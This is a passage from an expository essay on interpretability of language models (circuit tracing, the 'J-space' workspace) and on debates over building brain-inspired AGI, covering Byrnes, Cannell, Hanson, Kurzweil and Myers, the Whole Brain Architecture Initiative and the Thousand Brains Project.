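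When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered Austin. The graph contained a direct link between Dallas and Austin, which the model may have memorised, but it also contained a path through features that represent Texas. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento, so the intermediate step was part of how it reached the answer.

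Another prompt was for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Changing those features there altered the second line's last word, while making the same change elsewhere had no effect. The team found features for planned rhymes in about half the poems it examined.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are all successes. The researchers chose the prompts, and even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so the figure doesn't mean that they can explain a quarter of everything the model does.

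Interventions can mislead too, because an experimenter has to choose what replaces the normal activity. Jonas and Kording, for example, forced each transistor on, and might have got different results by forcing it off. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), researchers removed the same units from language models in two ways, by setting them to zero and by giving them values from other inputs. The two methods "disagree completely" about what those units do. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as still "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers have many interesting results but agree little on the basic concepts, even though they can measure and manipulate these models far more thoroughly than any brain.

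### A shared workspace

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described what may be a larger part of a language model. They looked for activity that makes the model more likely to use a particular word, either immediately or later. If h is the activity at some layer and h′ is the activity at the last layer, for the same word or a later one, they calculated

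J = average of ∂h′/∂h

over a thousand samples of text. Multiplying h by J roughly predicts its effect on the last layer, and the model's own output weights convert that into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The team calls this tool the J-lens. It calls the activity made up of a few of these word-related patterns the J-space.

In one test, the team asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The J-lens showed "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54 per cent of the time in the smallest of three Claude models and 70 per cent in the other two.

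The J-space accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activity, so the team checked whether the rest could have the same effect. They estimated the full pattern for each intermediate concept by another method and split it into portions inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside portion changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the outside portion. When they swapped the outside portion while holding the J-space at its original values, the rate fell to 6 per cent.

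Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. The team gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Suppressing the J-space more broadly reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative.

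Those multi-step questions may be harder than the other tasks. The Spanish passage is better evidence, because both tasks used the same text, and writing fluent Spanish is not obviously easier than naming a Spanish-language author.

The team compares the J-space to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processors and a shared workspace that makes a small amount of information available to all of them. In a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache find several close similarities. But Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the rest of the model consists of separate, encapsulated processors. Fodor expected such modules to be easier to explain than reasoning, but in these models researchers partly understand multi-step reasoning and have found no clear way to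 divide the more automatic processing around it into modules.

Most of this work comes from one company studying its own models, although *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model. The J-lens also detects only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and it lists them without showing how they relate to one another. Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

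### Understanding how a network learns

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest that researchers may be looking for understanding in the wrong place. In under 100 lines of code, engineers can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They understand this code well enough to teach it to students and modify it to solve new problems, but they get no comparable understanding from the millions of trained weights.

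The argument depends on how far one can compress what a network has learned. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, yet three rules are enough to avoid losing. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go equally well. Recognising everyday objects also takes many facts that don't follow from one another, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Lillicrap and Kording expect a network that has learned such things to have no short description that works as well as the network itself. When they wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on a standard set of photographs to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the compressed networks.

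They conclude that the most promising way to understand a network is through its objective, layout and learning rule, and they recommend the same approach to neuroscientists. A human genome contains at most about six billion bits, so the instructions for building a brain must be far more compact than what the brain later learns. They reject a comparison with gases, which physicists can describe by temperature and pressure instead of atom by atom, because gas atoms are interchangeable, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

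The addition network fits their argument in that its 226,000 weights reduce to five frequencies and some school trigonometry because addition itself has a short description. But their approach leaves out what changed during training. The network had the same layout, objective and learning rule after 5,000 passes as after 15,000, and it got all the training sums right at both points, but only the later version could do new sums. Nanda and colleagues had to examine the network itself to find out why.

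Lillicrap and Kording admit that they can know a network's code without knowing how it classifies an image as a cat and not a dog. People need that kind of explanation to understand why a model gave a particular answer, or to predict whether it will fail on an unusual input. The explanation can be partial, as with the path through Texas, which explains part of one answer. Lillicrap and Kording are probably right that nobody will compress everything a large model has learned into a readable account, but that doesn't rule out useful explanations of many particular behaviours.

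Neuroscientists who take their advice would also have to work out the brain's learning rules from experiments on the same tangled tissue, whereas engineers already know their network's learning rule because they wrote it.

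## Building a general AI from the brain's design principles

Steven Byrnes thinks engineers can build AGI along the brain's lines even if neuroscientists never untangle most of its circuits. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Even simple parts can produce regular behaviour for reasons too complicated to explain, and neurons are not simple. Besides its main way of turning inputs into outputs, each neuron probably has dozens of minor ones that evolution sometimes uses.
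2. Scientists may therefore never explain how the brain carries out some of its tasks.
3. But a circuit that does something useful must exploit some regularity in the animal's surroundings.
4. People can find out what the circuit achieves and why it helps.
5. They can then write ordinary code that does the same useful thing, without copying the circuit.

Part of Byrnes's evidence for the first step comes from mathematics. The busy beaver problem is to find the most 1s that a very simple computer with n internal states can write before it stops. Solving it requires working out which programs ever stop, and when Byrnes wrote, mathematicians had not managed this even for n = 5. An online collaboration settled that case in 2024, so some of those programs were easier to understand than they had seemed. But for large enough n, no one can prove the answer from the standard axioms of mathematics.

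### Testing the middle step

The network that learned to add numbers modulo 113 fits steps 3 to 5 perfectly, because a programmer can replace it with one line of code. But the programmer knows what to write only because researchers chose the task. Neuroscientists have to work out what a cortical column is for, which can be hard even if its function is simple.

Step 4 also assumes that the regularity is short enough to state. Much of what people know isn't, because it is a long list of separate facts. Byrnes avoids this problem by applying his argument to how the neocortex learns, not to what it has learned. He describes the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex, as a fairly uniform machine that builds a predictive model and uses it to choose actions that bring rewards. Any feature that improves such a machine should be explainable in those terms, for example as making its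 predictions more accurate or its search smarter. If cortical areas differ more than he thinks, engineers may need a separate explanation for each difference.

He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he locates most evolved instincts. An instinct might help in 500 situations that our ancestors often met and do harm in another 499. Suppose each situation raises or lowers the expected number of offspring by 0.1 per cent. The instinct then has a net benefit of 0.1 per cent. In a population of 10,000, selection usually outweighs chance once an advantage exceeds about

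1 / (2 × 10,000) = 0.005%

so selection would keep the instinct. It does exploit a regularity, as step 3 requires, but the regularity is a list of 999 situations and how often each occurs. Step 4 fails because there is no tidier account of what the instinct is for.

Byrnes concludes that the main principles of human intelligence should be easier to understand than the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm. He later clarified that the comparison is uneven. By understanding human intelligence, he means explaining a known set of abilities, such as holding conversations and inventing technology, whereas understanding the worm means explaining every way its neurons help it survive, including responses to events that happen once in five generations.

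In the comments on the post, he adds that humans have complex social instincts outside the neocortex. He doesn't think engineers need to understand these instincts to build AGI, but he thinks understanding them would help a great deal in building an AGI whose goals fit ours.

### One learning system or many mechanisms

Byrnes's argument works best if the brain learns most of what it knows. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, defended a strong version of that view in 2015, describing the brain as a universal learning machine. In his account, genes supply the learning rules, a rough layout, a system of rewards and a few simple circuits, and experience supplies everything else. He contrasted this with evolved modularity, a theory associated with the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. In that theory, natural selection built many specialised mechanisms, and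 learning mostly adjusts them.

Cannell's evidence included the ferrets whose auditory cortex learned to process visual input, and blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes. Lore Thaler and colleagues scanned two such people in 2011 and found that the echoes activated parts of the cortex that normally process vision. Humans are unlikely to have inherited a special mechanism for this.

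Readers objected that the same brain areas do the same jobs in nearly everyone. Cannell answered that location could explain much of this, since the primary visual cortex lies where signals from the eyes arrive. Readers also pointed out that some animals can do complicated things almost from birth. A foal that stands and follows its mother within hours has had little time to learn how. This is good evidence for innate mechanisms somewhere in the nervous system, but they could be in the brainstem and spinal cord, so the cortex could still be a general learner.

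Engineers have much less to build if Cannell is right than if evolved modularity is. On Cannell's view, they need one good learning procedure, a sensible layout and suitable training, and they can add most skills by giving the system more experience. If evolved modularity is right, they have to understand and rebuild many mechanisms, and progress on face recognition may not help them with language.

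Cannell expected AGI around when people could train networks about as large as the brain. He estimated that one graphics processor could already train a network with about 10 billion connections. From this, one reader calculated that matching the brain's 150 trillion synapses would take 15,000 processors.

### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson doubts that the brain's design is so compact. In *How Good 99% Brains?*, he compares the brain to software, where a part's size can be measured by its lines of code or by the computing resources it uses. Lines of code roughly indicate how hard the part is to create and understand, but Hanson thinks a brain region's volume mostly reflects resources. Researchers will probably understand the parts with the least code first, so the easiest quarter of the brain's volume might contain 1 per cent of its code or less. They could understand 99 per cent of the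 volume and still be far from building anything as useful as a human brain.

The cerebellum has about four fifths of the brain's neurons, but it is built from a few cell types in a very regular pattern. Someone who understood it completely would understand most of the brain's neurons but perhaps very little of the brain's overall design.

Hanson also thinks that the more parts there are, the less likely researchers are to understand them all before they can copy a brain. Suppose AGI requires every part, and that by the time copying is possible researchers have a 99 per cent chance of understanding any given one. If these chances are independent, the probability of understanding all n parts is

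0.99ⁿ

This is 90 per cent for 10 parts, 37 per cent for 100 and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000.

The assumption that every part is necessary is weak. Hanson himself says that cutting the most self-contained 1 per cent of a program's code would probably do fairly little damage. In 2014 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman who had no cerebellum. She walked unsteadily and slurred her speech, but her intellectual impairment was mild. A machine for intellectual work could probably do without other parts of the brain too.

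Software that can do many things usually has a lot of code, so Hanson infers that the brain, which can also do many things, does too. He sums up his view as "Content matters more than architecture." Cannell could accept this and reply that nobody has to write the content if a machine can learn it. A reader who commented on Hanson's post made a similar point, arguing that machine learning had already beaten hand-written programs on many AI problems.

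### Kurzweil, Myers and the genome

The size of the genome limits how much content can be innate. At a conference in August 2010, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used it to estimate the size of the brain's design. Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, gives the calculation. The genome has 3 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits to record:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 million bytes

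Kurzweil rounded this to 800 million bytes and said that lossless compression would reduce it to about 50 million. He assigned half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain. That would be about a million lines of code at 25 bytes per line.

Kurzweil overestimates how far the genome can be compressed. Lossless compression programs typically shrink a single human genome by only about a fifth. Leaving out DNA that seems to do nothing is a better way to reach a figure similar to his. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves about 8 per cent of the human genome, or some 60 million bytes. Kurzweil assigns half of his total to the brain, but that share is a guess, because many genes work both in the brain and elsewhere.

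The biologist PZ Myers objected in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome does not contain the brain's design. It specifies proteins and helps control when cells make them, and the brain grows through countless interactions between cells. One example he gave was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he estimated Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. But biologists had to do experiments to find out what RHEB does, because its function depends on several other proteins.

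Myers added that nobody could even predict how a protein folds from its sequence. That changed in 2020, when AlphaFold, a trained neural network, predicted the shapes of many proteins with high accuracy. It did so without simulating the physics of folding step by step, so engineers can sometimes get a useful result without reproducing the process nature uses. Myers was right that no computer would derive all of a protein's functions from its sequence by 2020.

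Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain by decoding the genome. He said he used the genome only to estimate an upper limit on the brain's complexity before it interacts with its environment. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) answered that development keeps adding information, so a small starting point does not limit the complexity of the result. He compared Kurzweil's argument to counting the transistors in a processor and concluding that all the software it runs must be simple.

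Mathematicians can make this dispute more precise. They define the complexity K of an object as the length of the shortest program that produces it. If G is the genome, C is the chemistry it relies on (including the contents of the egg cell) and E is everything else that affects development, then

K(brain) ≤ K(G) + K(C) + K(E) + a constant

Interactions that follow fixed rules can produce an intricate brain from a short description while adding almost nothing to K. Myers is right about information that comes from outside, which E includes. His comparison with software is an example, because programmers write software separately from the processor. Chance events during growth also add detail, but a working design doesn't have to reproduce the exact branches of one person's neurons.

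The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), pointed out that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex, for example, needs visual input to develop properly. This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's wording but a smaller one for an engineer, who can provide experience through training. Kurzweil himself had said that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it.

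Kurzweil also argued that the cortex is simpler than it looks because it repeats one module about a billion times. Myers and Novella replied that the copies differ, especially in their connections. Identifying one module among a billion takes about 30 bits. If the genome gave each module the address of just one partner, the list would take

10⁹ × 30 bits ≈ 3.75 billion bytes

or five times the size of the uncompressed genome. The genome therefore cannot list these connections one by one. They have to come from general rules, chance and experience, which is what Cannell's view requires.

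Kurzweil was right that the genome limits the innate design, but the limit is looser than his figure suggests because the genome relies on chemistry that a programmer might have to write out. Even 25 million bytes leaves room for 10,000 specialised mechanisms of 100 lines each, so the limit rules out neither Cannell's view nor evolved modularity. It also doesn't provide a way to find the design, because there are about 10 to the power of 60 million different files of 25 million bytes.

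Kurzweil said he expected people to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one. Novella remarked that "basic" is vague enough for Kurzweil to claim he was right at any point.

### The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative

Since 2015, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese organisation, has promoted a way of dividing this work. Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, explains that few people know enough about both neuroscience and software to build a brain-like AGI. The initiative therefore asks one group to write a specification, called a brain reference architecture, that programmers with little knowledge of neuroscience can follow.

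The specification has two linked diagrams. One shows the brain's anatomy, and its smallest unit is a group of neurons of the same type in the same region. Yamakawa thinks whole regions are too coarse to reproduce the brain's abilities, while modeling the chemistry inside neurons would make the software too complicated. The other diagram shows what each group might compute and what its signals might mean.

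His main example is the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons there signal a reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the reward an animal expects from its situation, and γ slightly discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9. If the animal expected 5 units of reward, received 2 and now expects 4 more, the error is 2 + 0.9 × 4 − 5 = 0.6. Things have gone slightly better than expected, so the animal should become more likely to repeat what it did. In Yamakawa's diagram, one group of neurons computes this error and another estimates the value of each action.

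Few regions have such a well-developed theory. For the rest, the initiative's designers map a region's anatomy and decide what the region does as a whole. They then list possible ways to divide that job among its circuits, and reject any that conflict with evidence from fields such as neuroscience, psychology and evolution. Ten functions can be assigned to ten circuits, one to each, in 3,628,800 ways, so the method depends on evidence that eliminates nearly all of them.

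Yamakawa acknowledges that decomposing the brain "as if it were an artifact" may not work, but argues that evolution has often given the brain's mechanisms a purpose. That supports asking what a region is for, but a circuit may still have several functions, just as the crab neuron takes part in two rhythms.

Reviewers check that the anatomical diagram matches published research and that the proposed functions would perform the task and fit the anatomy. Because neuroscientists often cannot choose between rival theories, the database may hold designs that contradict each other. Testers then compare the finished software with the specification. They can look at the software's structure, what each component does, how closely its activity resembles that of neurons, and how well the whole program performs. Yamakawa also suggests damaging the software and comparing its faults with the effects of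 brain injuries.

The software could pass most of these checks and still be unlike a brain if the specification is wrong. The most informative tests compare the software with data from neural recordings or brain injuries that its designers did not use.

Researchers first used the method to propose which part of the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, lets an animal track its position from its own movements. Others have used it to design probabilistic generative models, programs that represent how hidden causes produce what a machine observes. *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* (2021) applies it to the hippocampus, and *Brain-inspired probabilistic generative model for double articulation analysis of spoken language* (2022) to finding the units of speech. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (2021) proposes extending it to the entire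 brain.

Each of these models covers a particular region or task, and making them work together is a large job in itself. Yamakawa plans to merge components from different programs when they correspond to the same brain region, so that knowledge from one task can be used in another. The initiative was still active in 2026, when Yamakawa invited nominations for its prize (*WBAI Incentive Award 2026*).

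### The Thousand Brains Project

The Thousand Brains Project starts from one repeated unit, the cortical column, instead of a map of the whole brain. Jeff Hawkins, who leads work on the underlying theory, proposes that each column learns models of entire objects by combining what it senses with how the sensor moves. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Monty, the first program built on this idea.

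Monty's learning modules act as its cortical columns. Each receives information from a small patch of an object and stores what it finds there by position in a three-dimensional coordinate system. The team also took from anatomy the ideas that columns throughout the cortex influence movement and that learning strengthens links between things that occur together.

Suppose a module has stored a mug whose handle points at 30 degrees, and it now senses an edge like the handle's at 100 degrees. If the object is that mug, someone must have turned it by

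100 − 30 = 70 degrees

The module does the same calculation in three dimensions, using rotation matrices, for every stored point that might match. Each match gives a hypothesis about which object is present, how it is turned and where the sensor is. As the sensor moves, each hypothesis predicts what the sensor should find next, and the module raises or lowers its confidence in that hypothesis depending on how well the prediction fits.

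Monty can also choose informative movements. If its best hypotheses are a mug and a soup can, it lines up the two models and looks for the point on the mug that lies farthest from any point on the can. That point is usually on the handle, so it moves the sensor there. When several modules touch the same object, they adjust for the distance between their sensors and compare hypotheses, so they can identify it with fewer movements.

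Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator on 77 household objects. Monty learned each object in 14 orientations, then had to identify the object and its orientation when it was presented in five new ones. The team compared it with vision transformers, which are networks that process images. Most of these had already trained on 14 million photographs, and the team trained them further on 14 images of each object. They report that Monty generalised robustly and that its learning compared favourably with the transformers'. In *Major Milestone Alert*, the project claims that Monty outperformed them, learned new objects without overwriting old knowledge, and was eight orders of magnitude more efficient.

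The size of that last advantage depends heavily on which training one counts. The main transformer's further training involved about 27,000 image presentations (1,078 images, 25 times each), but a single pass through the 14 million photographs involves more than 500 times as many. The task also suits Monty, because each object appears alone and Monty's sensors report the direction and curvature of its surface. A design with three-dimensional geometry built in should need fewer examples to recognise a turned mug. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that Monty would do as well at language or mathematics, which Hawkins thinks the cortex represents in a similar way.

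Leadholm and colleagues tested how well Monty performs and did not try to reproduce the biology of a cortical column in detail. Monty could therefore succeed even if Hawkins is wrong about the cortex, so its success is weak evidence about brains. The approach is still sensible engineering, especially since neuroscientists disagree about whether columns have any common function.

*The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) calls Monty a simple, first-generation implementation. According to the video outline of *Meet Monty 2026*, people were still asking its developers in December 2025 how they would extend it to abstract thought and planning. In January 2026, in *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models*, the team discussed whether to publish a paper on models of objects made of other objects or spend more time on development.

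### What today's AI adds to the dispute

As of October 2026, the most general AI systems are large trained networks, mainly language models, which can hold conversations, write software and solve difficult mathematical problems. People disagree about whether any of them counts as AGI. Their designers borrowed some broad ideas from neuroscience and psychology, such as units that add up weighted inputs and learning from rewards, but very little of the brain's detailed architecture.

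Leadholm and colleagues describe several differences between deep networks and the brain. Most deep networks learn through backpropagation, which works out how every weight contributed to an error. Attempts to explain how a brain could do this are inconsistent with several facts of neurobiology. Deep networks also pass signals through many layers, whereas much of the cortex's processing uses a shallow hierarchy. Vision networks usually receive a large, sharp image all at once, while people see sharply in only a small area and have to move their eyes.

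This record mainly supports the design-first programme and Cannell's view of the work involved. Engineers wrote a fairly short learning procedure, and training supplied most of the abilities. They did not have to build the separate mechanism for each ability that someone using evolved modularity as a guide to AGI might have expected. The record also counts against Hanson's doubts about AI arriving before emulation, since language models now do many kinds of intellectual work while nobody has produced a generally accepted emulation of a worm. Hanson was right that an intelligent system needs a lot of content, but he underestimated how much of it a machine could acquire without anyone understanding it first.

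The evidence is weaker on how brains work, because a general learning procedure can be enough for a machine even if evolution built people differently. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, which reflects whatever innate mechanisms people have. A model could pick up the results of those mechanisms without having them, so its success does not show that the same learning procedure would have produced similar abilities from raw experience.

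These systems also do not confirm Byrnes's claim that people can understand the useful things a brain does and write them as readable code. Engineers can skip step 4 of his argument because training lets them obtain a useful function without being able to state it. We do not yet know whether the brain's own learning procedure has a readable description.

Knowing the answer could still be valuable. Leadholm and colleagues point out that language models train on far more text than any child hears. The brain may therefore use principles that would let machines learn from less. The two architecture programmes are looking for such principles, and the success of a different method doesn't show that they don't exist.

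Some neuroscientists are now relying less on anatomy in their own models. A national programme in Japan originally defined a "digital brain" as a mathematical model built from anatomical and physiological data. In a presentation included in Hokuto Kazama's *Report from the Brain Science Working Group* (2026), the project's leader, Shigeo Okabe, explains why that definition proved too narrow. Researchers can design models that help predict brain function without starting from such data, and the rapid growth of AI has increased the number of predictive models whose internal structure is hard to access. Such a model might help doctors predict the course of a disease, but engineers would not learn from it which of the brain's design principles to borrow.
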